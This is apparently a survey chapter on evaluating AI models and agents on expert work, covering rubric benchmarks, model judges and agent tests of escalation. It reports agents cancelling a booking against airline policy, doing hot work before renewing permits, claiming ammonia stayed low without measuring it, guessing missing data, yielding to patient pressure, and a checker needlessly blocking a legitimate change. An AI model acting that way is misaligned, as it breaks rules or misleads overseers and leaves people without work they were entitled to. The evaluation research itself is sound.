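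Two experts graded each answer without knowing which model wrote it. They marked every checklist item as a hit, a partial hit (worth half) or a miss, rated the answer on five qualities, and ranked all the answers to each question. Each expert spent about five hours per question, and the grading took more than 4,000 hours in total. An answer counts as solved if its average rating is at least 3 and it meets at least 60 percent of its checklist. The "Solve Rate" is the share of answers that are solved.

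For 33 questions, the authors also wrote their own ideal answers, which two other experts graded blind together with the models'.

| Who answered | Solve Rate, all 413 | Solve Rate, the 33 | Checklist, the 33 | Rating, the 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | n/a | 92.4% | 94.9% | 4.33 |
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 39.4% | 54.8% | 4.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 33.3% | 51.0% | 3.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 21.2% | 46.6% | 3.62 |
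| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 24.2% | 45.3% | 3.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 12.1% | 37.8% | 3.16 |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 13.6% | 36.9% | 3.05 |

On the same 33 questions, the experts' answers passed in 61 of 66 gradings (92.4 percent) and Fable 5's in 26 (39.4 percent). This gap is wider than the one in the headline comparison, which sets the experts' 92.4 percent against 56.9 percent for Fable 5 on a different set of questions.

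Arnal and colleagues' conclusion that the models fall well below the professional standard is less certain given the last two columns. Graders rated the experts' answers only 0.29 points above Fable 5's on a five-point scale, while the checklist scores differed by 40 percentage points. Most of the gap in Solve Rate therefore comes from the checklist.

### The advantage of having written the checklist

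The person who wrote each expert answer had also written its checklist. One item on the grocery checklist is a comparison of labor costs with and without entering Italy. The checklist's author was unlikely to leave this out, but a model had to guess that it was wanted. An experienced grocery executive who had never seen the checklist would also have had to guess, but no such person took the test.

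The way the questions were made probably increased this advantage. A screening model rejected questions that gave away items on their checklists. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model than most of those tested, then answered each question five times, and another model graded the answers. If the answers met more than 60 percent of the checklist on average, the author had to rewrite something and try again. Authors needed about 30 attempts per question.

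Selecting cases that a model fails distorts comparisons with people, as it can in APEX-Agents and XpertBench. In EuroExec, question writers could also rewrite the checklist, which is the answer key. A writer whose question kept failing the selection test could replace a requirement that Haiku met with one that it missed, so the final checklists probably include some requirements that few readers would infer from the question.

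The rankings are better evidence in the experts' favor. Graders ranked the expert's answer first of seven in 74 percent of cases, and the checklist didn't require them to. But they had also seen the checklist, which may have influenced what they valued. An evaluator could address both problems by having a second expert write an answer without seeing the checklist and a separate group rank the answers without it.

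The pass mark also turns small differences in checklist score into large differences in Solve Rate. Fable 5's average rating was almost the same on the 33 questions (4.04) as on all 413 (4.14). Its average checklist score was below the 60 percent pass mark on the 33 questions (54.8 percent) and above it on the full set (61.9 percent). This 7-point difference came with a 17.5-point difference in Solve Rate.

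The study's five authors all work for Sovrano AI, an AI company that may have a commercial interest in showing that leading models fall short on European work. Blind grading limits how much that interest could affect the grades, but the interest could still have affected the checklists or the pass mark.

### Graders who disagree can still agree on the order of models

Two experts graded the same model's memo for the grocery chain. One gave it an average rating of 4.2 and the other 1.8. They nearly agreed on the checklist, where one credited the memo with 2 of the 8 items and the other with 1.5.

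Such disagreement was common. Kendall's tau between two graders' rankings of the same answers averaged 0.34. The average was 0.35 for rankings derived from their ratings and 0.43 for rankings derived from their checklists. Six answers form 15 pairs, so a tau of 0.34 means that two graders put about 10 of the 15 pairs in the same order, compared with 7.5 expected by chance.

Yet the models' ranking hardly depended on who graded them. Arnal and colleagues recalculated the Solve Rates from the ten most lenient graders and from the ten harshest. Both groups ranked the models in the same order as the full set of graders, except that the harshest ten could not distinguish Fable 5 from GPT-5.5.

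These results are compatible because averaging over many questions removes most of the noise. Suppose a grader prefers model A's answer to model B's 60 percent of the time. Two such graders, deciding independently, agree on only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of questions, barely more than chance. But if one grader compares the models on each of 413 questions, A should win about 248, give or take about 10. B would win more questions than A only if A's count fell more than 41 below that, which would happen about once in 60,000 tries.

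With 33 questions, B would finish ahead about one time in eight. On the actual 33-question subset, Gemini 3.1 Pro overtook Claude Opus 4.8, and Mistral Large overtook GLM-5.2.

A company can therefore use the averages to choose between two models, but it can't rely on one grader's verdict to decide whether to send a particular memo to its board, however stable the ranking of models is. A stable ranking also doesn't rule out preferences that all the graders share.

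### PRBench, HealthBench and GDPval

Other benchmarks write and weight their criteria differently. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, had 182 professionals write 1,100 questions in finance and law, with 10 to 30 criteria each. The writer first decides how important a criterion is and then gives it a weight, from +10 for something an adequate answer must contain to −10 for an error that ruins the answer. The score is

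score = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

Suppose a rubric has three desirable criteria weighted +10, +7 and +3 and an error weighted −8. An answer that meets the first two and also makes the error scores (10 + 7 − 8) / 20 = 0.45.

A second set of experts reviewed the finished criteria and accepted 93.9 percent of them. This is limited evidence of agreement, since it is easier to accept an item on someone else's list as reasonable than to produce the same list. When two experts graded the same answers against the criteria, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59.

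OpenAI's HealthBench applies about 48,000 criteria to 5,000 medical conversations (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*). Physicians also checked a sample of answers against 34 shared criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed the resulting 60,896 verdicts and found that the physicians split on 22.5 percent of cases. Because 77 percent of all verdicts were "met", two physicians would agree about 65 percent of the time by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is a little under 0.4.

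When a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds that graders disagreed were about two and a half times as high. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. This supports fixing the case before blaming the graders, although these flaws explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also treat the 81.8 percent of variation in verdicts that neither the physician nor the criterion explains as noise. That overstates the noise, because their statistical model has no term for the answer being graded, so the figure includes real differences between good and bad answers.

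In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench for clinicians' own work. According to Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional*, three or more physicians wrote each rubric and revised it in three phases, and the examples were chosen partly because they were hard for OpenAI's models. Even so, GPT-5.4 outscored physicians who had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

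This is the opposite of EuroExec's result. Medicine and business strategy are different work, but the results may also differ partly because several physicians had to agree on each rubric, while in EuroExec one person wrote the question, the checklist and the expert answer.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) relied mainly on blind comparison. Professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks that take an average of seven hours, along with their own finished work. Other experts in the same occupation then compared that work with a model's. With a win for the model scored as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, two graders' agreement is 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 71 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected if graders picked winners by coin flip.

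The study also shows that work ranked below a professional's can vary widely in quality. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They called about 29 percent of the losses bad or catastrophic, and in 23 percent they thought GPT-5 had done better.

The benchmarks' leading scores use different scales, so they can't be compared with one another:

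| Benchmark | Score | Model and date |
|---|---|---|
| PRBench, finance and law | 0.51 and 0.50 | November 2025 |
| PRBench, hardest half | 0.39 and 0.37 | November 2025 |
| HealthBench | 67.2% | GPT-5, 2025 |
| HealthBench Professional | 59.0 | GPT-5.4, April 2026 |
| GDPval, wins and ties | 70.9% | December 2025 |

The HealthBench score comes from OpenAI, the 59.0 from iatroX's *HealthBench Professional and the New Race to Benchmark Clinical AI Properly*, and the 70.9 percent from Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*. The best model in GDPval's original study, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 percent. As of June 2026, Artificial Analysis, which runs GDPval with its own points system, ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first with 1890 points, ahead of GPT-5.5.

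### Judgment or completeness

A high score on a rubric can mean that a model decides well or that it mentions everything. To tell which of these a criterion tests, evaluators can ask how a well-informed writer could fail it. It tests judgment if the writer could fail by weighing the facts badly, and completeness if the only way to fail is to leave something out.

Of the categories PRBench uses to label its criteria, "application of law to the facts" and "handling uncertainty" sound most like judgment, and "supplemental insight" sounds like completeness. But the labels are only a rough guide to what each criterion tests. In one finance task, about how a bank should prepare for a shortage of cash, a criterion under "handling uncertainty" gives 7 points for stating at least five of seven listed assumptions. A bank treasurer who saw that only two of them mattered, and stated only those two, would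 get none of the 7 points.

Better examples come from a legal task in which a police officer has arrested a man for recording him. The rubric gives credit for arguing that an officer doing his duty in a public place can't reasonably expect privacy. It deducts points for raising generic defenses, such as the right to a speedy trial. Negative criteria like this one test judgment about relevance and discourage answers that list every possible defense.

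Five of the eight items on EuroExec's grocery checklist check for figures, cost breakdowns or comparisons. A memo could pass the checklist on those five alone, whatever it recommended, though it would still need an average rating of 3. Completeness matters because a board needs to know what a plan will cost, but such a checklist is weak evidence of whether the model picked the right plan.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, found a cleaner way to separate the two. They tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat, using 17,688 criteria. The models saw only what was known at the time of each decision. For many criteria, a grader could record a failure as either an error or an omission:

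| Stage of care | Decisions omitted | Decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests before diagnosis | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Staging the cancer | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Follow-up after treatment | 30.4% | 1.0% |

An ordinary rubric would have recorded all of these errors as lost points. A reminder might get a model to include many of the omitted tests, but it wouldn't correct a misreading of how far a tumor has spread.

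Zhang and colleagues also varied how much the request spelled out, while keeping the patients and criteria the same. All 30 models scored lower on decisions when the request was broad, by a median of about 10 points. GPT-5 also did worse on GDPval with prompts cut to 42 percent of their original length. Working out what a vague request calls for is part of judgment, so these lower scores may reflect a real weakness. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a lower score on a broad request means the answer covered fewer of the predefined requirements, and the answer may still have been correct.

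### How a model judge grades

Expert grading is slow, so most rubric benchmarks use a model judge. The judge typically receives the question, the answer and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the answer meets that criterion. A program then adds up the weights of the criteria met. Judging whether a memo names a deputy for the manager takes much less expertise than writing a good memo, so PRBench requires every criterion to contain all the information needed to apply it.

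Simpler automatic methods don't work well on long written answers. One standard measure counts the words an answer shares with an expert's. On a sample of EuroExec questions, it gave five of the six models almost identical scores, between 0.41 and 0.43.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that model judges tend to favor long answers and answers that resemble their own output, and may accept a plausible claim without checking it. Newer judges can run code or search for evidence. GDPval's automatic grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time overall, but less often when it graded strong OpenAI models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) found that three model judges using GDPval's rubrics agreed with each other on 72 to 77 percent of verdicts.

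On narrow criteria, good model judges agree with experts almost as well as experts agree with each other. In PRBench, the judge's average kappa with two experts was 0.60, and the experts' kappa with each other was 0.59. In the cancer study, three clinicians graded 108 answers. They agreed with the judge on 80.1 percent of verdicts and with one another on 84.0 percent. Agreement was lowest on criteria about the patient's current condition and whether the evidence was enough to settle it, at 69.0 percent with the judge and 69.3 percent among the clinicians. On those criteria, the judge matched a clinician's verdict about as often as another clinician did, but that is a low standard because the clinicians often disagreed.

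### A judge that agrees with people better than they agree with each other

Arnal and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was not one of the six models tested, grade all of EuroExec. Its rankings had a tau of 0.47 to 0.51 with individual experts' rankings, compared with 0.34 to 0.43 between experts. It also put the models further apart:

| | Experts' grades | Judge's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, rating | 4.14 | 4.54 |
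| Mistral Large, rating | 3.04 | 2.72 |
| Fable 5, checklist | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| Mistral Large, checklist | 37.8% | 27.2% |

Arnal and colleagues regard the higher correlation as an artifact of these exaggerated gaps. They think the judge overrates strong models, underrates weak ones and misses the variety in expert opinion. Their description fits the judge's ratings better than its checklist grades, because on the checklists it graded every model more strictly than the experts did.

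The opposing view is that the judge is the more reliable grader. An expert's grade reflects a view of quality that other experts largely share, plus the expert's own tastes and mood that day. A model has learned from the writing of a great many people, so its grades may be close to the average of many graders. Suppose each expert's grades correlate at 0.6 with those of an imaginary panel of thousands, the judge's grades correlate with the panel's at 0.8, and the errors of the experts and the judge are all independent. Two experts' grades then correlate with each other at only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while the judge's grades correlate with each expert's at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

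Those figures are close to the ones in EuroExec, though tau is a different kind of correlation. Exaggeration alone can't explain the result, because tau depends only on the order of the answers, and stretching the scores doesn't change that.

In a stronger version of the artifact argument, the judge recognizes each model's style and always ranks Fable 5 first and Mistral Large last. Its rankings would correlate fairly well with the experts' judgments, because that order is usually about right, but they would exaggerate the gaps between models and miss any question on which Fable 5 gave terrible advice. An evaluator can test for this by applying one fixed order of models to every question and measuring how well it matches the experts' judgments. If the fixed order matches them as well as the judge does, the judge adds little information about individual answers.

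A single judge also brings the same bias to every grade, while the different biases of 47 experts partly cancel out. On this evidence, a model judge is good enough to rank models, but experts should check any score that depends on a pass mark. If EuroExec's judge, Mistral Large, had decided which answers met 60 percent of their checklists, it would probably have failed many that the experts passed.

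### When a checklist fails a sound answer

Return to the supplier's e-mail, and suppose the agent has to write a plan for the next hour. A treasurer writes this checklist, weighted as in PRBench:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Withholds payment to the new account | +10 |
| Confirms the change by calling the number in the contract | +8 |
| Warns the plant that its line may stop | +7 |
| Asks the supplier's sales office to ship on a promise of payment | +6 |
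| Finds another manager to approve the plan | +5 |

The agent looks up the plant's stock, which the treasurer didn't think to do, and finds enough castings for nine days. It recommends holding the payment, calling the number in the contract in the morning, and leaving a note for the manager, who lands at six. This is probably the best plan, since a late payment won't stop the line. It meets the first two criteria and scores 18/36, or 50 percent, which is below EuroExec's pass mark. A second agent scores 100 percent by doing all five things on the list, although it never checks the stock and alarms the plant unnecessarily.

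Experts who graded the two plans blind would probably prefer the first and rate it higher overall. A model judge that applied the checklist faithfully would repeat the checklist's mistake every time.

A fair checklist can also mislead as a measure of judgment. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar et al., 2026) asked agents to choose a restaurant for a group from conflicting records and to name the files behind the choice. The agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed all nine checks in only 220. In 518 attempts, their only failure was not naming the required files. The request asked for those files, so the agents deserved to lose credit, but the 26 percent pass rate does not show that they almost always made the right choice.

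Checklist authors can prevent some of these failures by describing what an answer should achieve instead of the steps their own answer took. The criterion "Keeps the line supplied, or shows that it is not at risk" would have given the first agent its points. The physicians who helped build *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of online medical consultations, revised or removed criteria that were too specific to the original doctor's reply. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) uses a model to write its rubrics and instructs it to write criteria that check the reasoning instead of the conclusion wherever a claim is debatable.

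No checklist writer will foresee every good plan, so it also helps to collect overall ratings and reread the answers that get a high rating but a low checklist score. One expert rated the grocery memo 4.2 but found that it met only a quarter of its checklist. The memo may have been unsound, since both graders marked down its reasoning. A third expert could settle that in about an hour, and if the memo was sound, the checklist needs changing before anyone uses it to grade another model.

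## Testing whether agents notice problems, ask and escalate

A grader can't tell from a finished memo how the agent worked, and in the supplier's case most of the judgment comes before the memo. The grader needs to know whether the agent compared the new bank details with the old record, and whether it telephoned before or after releasing the money. Evaluators therefore run agents in test environments with files and tools, and log every action.

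### What a log of actions shows

*OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 382 tasks from 100 professional scenarios, such as triaging emergency patients and valuing property. A language model simulates the environment by generating a plausible response each time the agent uses a tool.

In one task, the agent has to certify new oxygen lines in a hospital room where the safety certificate has expired. Claude Opus 4.6 renewed the permits and then brazed the pipes. DeepSeek V3.2 brazed the pipes and then renewed the permits. The permits were valid at the end of both runs, so only the order of the actions shows that DeepSeek did hot work without one. (It also left the oxygen valve shut, which an inspector would have found.)

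In another task, two agents mixed the water in a fish farm's basin, which can stir up toxic ammonia from the bottom. Opus measured the bottom water again afterwards. Qwen 3.5 Plus checked the equipment instead and reported that ammonia had stayed low, but a reader couldn't tell from the report that it hadn't measured the ammonia.

For the supplier payment, an evaluator could look for these signs:

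| Question | Evidence in the log |
|---|---|
| Did the agent notice the problem? | It opens the supplier's old record after reading the e-mail |
| Did it look for missing facts? | It finds the telephone number in the contract |
| Did it ask in time? | It messages the manager while the manager can still answer |
| Did it resist pressure? | The "supplier" calls twice to insist, and the payment still waits |
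| Did it stop before an irreversible step? | No money goes to the new account until someone confirms it |

Logs can also mislead evaluators. An agent can open a record without registering its contents, or hold a payment only because the payment tool failed. Evaluators should therefore also ask the agent for its reasons.

### A cost rule for asking

A simple rule covers when to ask. The agent should interrupt someone if

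chance of error × cost of the error > cost of interrupting

The chance of error here is the chance that the agent's own choice would be wrong. Suppose the agent estimates a 2 percent chance of fraud. Holding the supplier's payment becomes cheaper only at 20 percent, so without help the agent would pay. Paying a thief would cost the company $200,000 more than holding the payment, since the production line would stop either way. The expected cost of the error is 0.02 × $200,000, or $4,000. If a call to the manager takes $100 of the manager's time, the agent should call.

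The agent should also call at much lower levels of suspicion, down to a chance of one in 2,000, where the expected cost of not calling equals the cost of the call. But if the same e-mail concerned a $200 invoice, and nothing else depended on it, the expected cost of not calling would be $4 and the call wouldn't be worth making. The agent also shouldn't ask about the other 38 invoices in the queue, because that would cost $3,800 and there is nothing wrong with them.

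The cost of asking depends on when the agent asks. A question costs $100 only while the manager can answer it. Once the manager is on a plane that lands at 6:00, waiting for an answer means missing the 4:00 deadline and stopping the line, which costs $50,000. Waiting is then the same as holding the payment, and it makes sense only if the chance of fraud is above 20 percent. An agent that reads its mail at 2:10 may still be able to ask cheaply, but by 3:20 asking is very expensive.

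Doctors face the same trade-off when they order tests. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) gives the example of a patient bleeding inside the skull, who needs surgery too urgently to have a 30-minute heart ultrasound first.

The rule assumes the manager's answer will settle the matter. If the manager would recognize only half of all frauds, asking is worth half as much. The cost of interrupting also rises as the agent asks more often, because a manager who gets forty questions a day will start approving requests without reading them. The rule's biggest weakness is that the agent has to estimate the chance of error itself. An agent that sees nothing odd in the e-mail will put that chance near zero, so it will pay the thief even though it applied the rule correctly.

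### What developers say they expect

Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), a long document about how Claude should behave. It generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, and concedes that this comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". It says Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks as a fault. Claude should raise concerns before it starts a task, as a surgeon should decline an operation instead of stopping halfway through. It should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request. The document also rejects the idea that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe.

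OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) sets similar expectations for how its models should behave. A model should identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, "ask clarifying questions as appropriate", and control side effects. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, agents should fill in missing details themselves while being careful about real-world effects.

Evaluators can easily check a log to see whether the agent raised a concern before starting the work or halfway through it, and whether it did something it couldn't undo. The phrases "genuinely ambiguous", "more than necessary" and "as appropriate" are much harder to test, because they set no threshold. One agent might call the manager when the chance of fraud is one in 2,000 and another only when it is one in 20, and both could fit either company's description.

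An evaluator can supply the missing numbers by stating in the instructions what an interruption costs. The evaluator can then raise the payment from $200 to $200,000 in steps and see at what amount the agent begins to ask. The company still has to decide what that amount should be.

Askell and Carlsmith also expect Claude to point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one it was asked about. Evaluators can test that by planting a second bug without mentioning it.

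### Problems that nobody mentions

Hu and colleagues did something like this with nine of their models by making the tools unreliable. In some runs, tools returned visible errors, such as a timeout. In others, they failed silently by leaving out fields, cutting lists short or returning old values. Each run had two faults by default, each lasting two tool calls, and an agent that kept trying would eventually get the right data.

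| Share of tasks completed | No faults | Visible errors | Silent faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 75.9% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 73.3% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 68.1% | 53.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 50.0% | 40.6% |
| Average of all nine | 67.5% | 62.6% | 53.4% |

All nine models did worse with silent faults than with visible errors. These models are now several releases old, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current agents. But anyone who has managed people would expect silent faults to be harder, because no error message alerts the agent when, for example, a list is shorter than it should be.

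One task asks whether a 15-unit apartment building earns at least 1.20 times its debt payments, as the lender requires. The tool returned records for only 2 of the 15 units. Opus noticed, fetched the records again, got all 15, and calculated 1.19, so the building fails. Kimi K2.5 also fetched the records again, but the fault was still active and it got the same two units. It then assumed that the other 13 were like them, calculated 1.72, and concluded that the building met the requirement.

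Kimi noticed the gap in the data and tried to fix it, so Hu and colleagues are a little unfair to blame it for accepting incomplete data. Opus was lucky that its second request worked. Kimi's real mistake was guessing afterwards instead of trying a third time or reporting that it couldn't answer. Evaluators need a log to distinguish these failures, because a completion rate doesn't show what the agent did.

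The drop in the table also can't all be due to inattention. An agent could notice the problem with the two-unit list because another tool had reported 15 units. With an out-of-date value, there may be no such clue, and then even a careful agent has no reason to check.

The simulated environment can also introduce errors. When GPT-5.2 simulated the environment instead of the usual Gemini model, it invented two empty rooms in an emergency department, and an agent failed for using one of them. Eight agents averaged 29.3 percent with GPT-5.2 as the simulator, compared with 67.9 percent with Gemini. With a third simulator, 24 of the 28 pairs of agents ranked in the same order as with Gemini, which suggests that a good simulator can be used to rank agents fairly well.

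Agents also need to notice problems in the client's situation that don't involve a malfunction. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests this in tax work. Surge AI sells training data and expert labor to AI developers, so it benefits commercially when models appear to need more of both. Its tax benchmark, published in October, has 50 assignments with 1,789 files in total, written and reviewed by tax professionals.

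In one assignment, a client called Anna wants to sell a condo that she moved out of in August 2024, and asks whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. On either date, she could exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax because she would have lived there for at least two of the previous five years. She stops meeting that requirement around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the whole exclusion if the sale is delayed past then. OpenAI's Astra did not mention that deadline in any of five attempts, while Claude Opus mentioned it in all five.

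Astra answered Anna's question, but a good adviser would also have told her about the deadline, because sales do fall through and she had no reason to know that the date mattered. The example also shows how small the difference is between noticing a problem and padding an answer. If an agent had listed every deadline in the tax code, Anna might not have found the one that applied to her.

Another client, an industrial services company, believes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log shows crews in five states. Here the agent has to doubt something the client told it.

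An attempt passes if it meets at least 95 percent of the assignment's criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate at 10.8 percent, followed by Fable 5.1 at 9.6 percent and Opus 5.5 at 9.2 percent. If each model made five attempts at every assignment, those rates correspond to 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, so their order means very little.

The 10.8 percent pass rate is also compatible with work that is mostly right. Suppose an assignment has 20 criteria and an agent has an 80 percent chance of meeting each one independently. It would meet at least 95 percent of them on only about 7 percent of attempts. Mostly right may still not be good enough for a tax return, but the score doesn't show whether an agent failed because it missed a deadline or because it made an arithmetic error.

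### Patients who won't take no for an answer

An agent can notice a problem and then let someone talk it out of acting. The thief who sent the e-mail may well call and sound annoyed, and so may the plant manager.

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of pressure in emergency medicine. A language model played a patient who wanted opioids for a strained back, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection, or a CT scan for a migraine, all of which the guidelines advise against. The model under test played the doctor and had the guidelines in its instructions. Over ten exchanges, the patient pressed the request using one of five tactics, such as fear or a cited study. Nineteen models from October 2025 each played the doctor in 75 conversations.

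Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini never gave in, and Mistral Medium 3.1 always gave in. All five tactics had nearly the same success rate, between 35 and 39 percent. The type of request mattered more, with doctors agreeing to 44 percent of requests for CT scans, 38 percent for antibiotics and 27 percent for opioids.

GPT-5 gave in 17 percent of the time overall, but the rate varied widely by type of request. It refused every request for opioids and antibiotics and agreed to 52 percent of those for CT scans. Peng and colleagues suggest that models resist when the harm is vivid, as with addiction, and give way when it is remote, as with radiation or a needless follow-up. They did not test that explanation, but evaluators should take it seriously because much of the harm in office work is remote.

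Three model judges decided whether the doctor had given in. They agreed almost perfectly with two physicians who read 95 of the conversations (kappa 0.94 to 0.96). The judges were worse at spotting evasion. They found none, while one physician thought the doctor had dodged the request in 5 percent of the conversations and the other in 11 percent. A model that changes the subject for ten turns can therefore be scored as having firmly refused.

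The patient was wrong in every conversation, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. The sinus patient, for example, had been ill for eight days, and the guidelines allow antibiotics after ten. Adding a matched patient who had been ill for eleven days, or who mentioned a worrying new symptom in the sixth exchange, would show whether a model was following the guideline or would refuse regardless.

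### A virtual emergency room

In a Wharton School study, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier tested an agent under time pressure. They connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to a commercial simulation for training medical students, in which a virtual patient gets worse if nobody acts and time keeps passing while the model reasons. The agent treated each of four patients (one each with low blood sugar, pneumonia, a stroke and heart failure) 60 times. The researchers compared its runs with 14,691 student runs and with those of one emergency physician, who treated each patient once.

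These are the results for the three emergency-room cases:

| | Agent | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the case | 95.0% | 89.3% |
| Average time | 303 seconds | 484 seconds |
| Correct final diagnosis | 82.8% | 83.6% |
| Recommended conversation with the patient | 22% | 62% |

The agent was fast and skipped most of the conversation. In the pneumonia case, the physician spoke to the patient first, while the agent usually did so only after several treatments. Talking to the patient is a large part of how doctors ask for missing facts. But we can't tell from these cases whether talking so little was a mistake, because the agent could complete them anyway. A patient with an unrecorded allergy to the usual antibiotic would have been a better test.

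The pneumonia case also shows that an agent can do well on its course of action and poorly on its diagnosis. The agent completed the case in 88 percent of runs but gave the expected diagnosis in only 55 percent, compared with 94 percent for students. In the other runs, it usually agreed that the patient had pneumonia but named sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, as the better answer. An evaluator who saw only the final diagnoses would think the agent much worse than the students, even though it completed the case more often than they did.

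The researchers repeatedly asked the agent how likely it thought each diagnosis was, to see whether it sought information sensibly. In the first two steps, 59 percent of its actions moved the probability of the true diagnosis by at least five points. In steps six and seven, only 29 percent did. This decline fits the cost rule, under which an agent should get the most useful facts first and stop when more facts would change little. But the agent still bought more than it needed, spending an average of $660 on tests in the two emergency cases that the physician completed, compared with the physician's $346.

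The comparison with people is weaker than the figure of 14,691 suggests. Only 640 users produced the 2,175 student runs of the pneumonia case, so many of those runs were probably by users who had already seen the patient. The physician ran out of time on the heart failure case, which Meincke and colleagues attribute to the unfamiliar controls.

### Testing the questions themselves

The scores from OccuBench and SycoEval-EM do not count needless questions, but in the Wharton simulation asking a question uses up time. In other tests the issue does not arise. APEX-Agents, for example, forbids agents to ask for help.

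To test whether an agent asks for information when it needs to, an evaluator can write each task in three versions. The first is complete, the second lacks a fact that would change the right action, such as whether the supplier has confirmed its new account, and the third lacks a fact that wouldn't, such as the name of the clerk who entered the invoice. A simulated manager answers the agent's questions. An agent with good judgment asks about the missing fact in the second version and proceeds without asking in the other two. Without the third version, an agent could score well by asking whenever it found a blank field.

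A question is also needless if the agent could have opened a file containing the answer. Some useful questions are badly worded. If the agent asks "Should I pay Harlow?", the manager has to investigate before answering. The manager can answer in ten seconds if the agent instead writes, "Harlow's bank details changed this morning and nobody answers at the number in the contract. Shall I hold the $200,000 and risk the line?" The evaluator can measure the difference by giving real managers both messages and timing their answers.

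### Different verdicts on the same run

Once an agent has acted, someone has to decide whether it acted correctly, and the method matters more than most users of benchmarks realize. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, a study from November, used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers and can change the company's database. Im ran 2,160 conversations and scored each one in several ways:

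- End-state scoring compares the final database, and a list of required actions, with an answer key.
- A model judge reads the conversation and the log of tool calls, and decides whether the agent succeeded. A second version also gets the company's policy.
- A check at the moment of commitment compares two facts, namely whether the task called for any change to the database and whether the agent made one. It needs no model.

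In one conversation, a customer asks to cancel a booking that the airline's policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends amicably. End-state scoring fails the run because the booking is gone, but the model judge passes it. The commitment check also fails the run and identifies the fault as a change that should not have happened.

End-state scoring and the model judge gave the same verdict on only 56.2 percent of runs. The judge was consistent, agreeing with itself 98.2 percent of the time, but it was lenient and passed 92 percent of the runs that end-state scoring failed.

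To find out who was right, Im and a colleague labeled 120 of the runs by hand. They found 11 forbidden changes like the cancellation, 53 runs in which the agent was wrong about whether or how to change the database, and 55 runs that were entirely correct.

| Method | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-state scoring | 11 | 40 | 9 |
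| Commitment check | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 1 | 6 to 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 5 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, with the policy | 11 | 51 | 40 |

The commitment check's perfect score in the first column is less impressive than it looks, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for no change, which is exactly what the check detects. The next column shows its weakness. In 25 of the 29 wrong decisions it missed, the agent was right to make a change but got the content or timing wrong. In the payments office, this check would catch an agent that paid when it should have held the payment, but not one that paid the right supplier ten times the amount owed.

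The small judge rated a polite conversation as having no problems. The stronger judge did better, but when given the policy, it marked most of the correct runs as failures along with the bad ones. The two human labelers also found policy compliance hard to judge, with a kappa of only 0.31 even after they met to agree on criteria. Im therefore does not rank the methods on policy compliance.

End-state scoring performs best overall, but it doesn't detect when an agent reaches a correct result recklessly. Im cites another study of the airline tasks, in which 8 to 17 percent of database changes broke policy even though the final record was right. Suppose Harlow really has changed banks. An agent that pays the new account without telephoning leaves the ledger in the same state as one that confirmed the change first. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to check in the log that the agent called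 the number in the contract before paying.

The study used two old models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, as agents, and the second labeler works at the same organization as Im. Neither limitation does much to justify scoring agents with an untested model judge.

Im also had a second model check each change before it went through, to prevent forbidden changes, but this made no significant difference. In one run the checker rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, because it received only the first 800 characters of each record and the order's status came at character 950. The system then stopped the run and handed the customer to a person. This would look like caution in a count of escalations, but the customer didn't need a person's help.

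### Acting too freely and escalating everything

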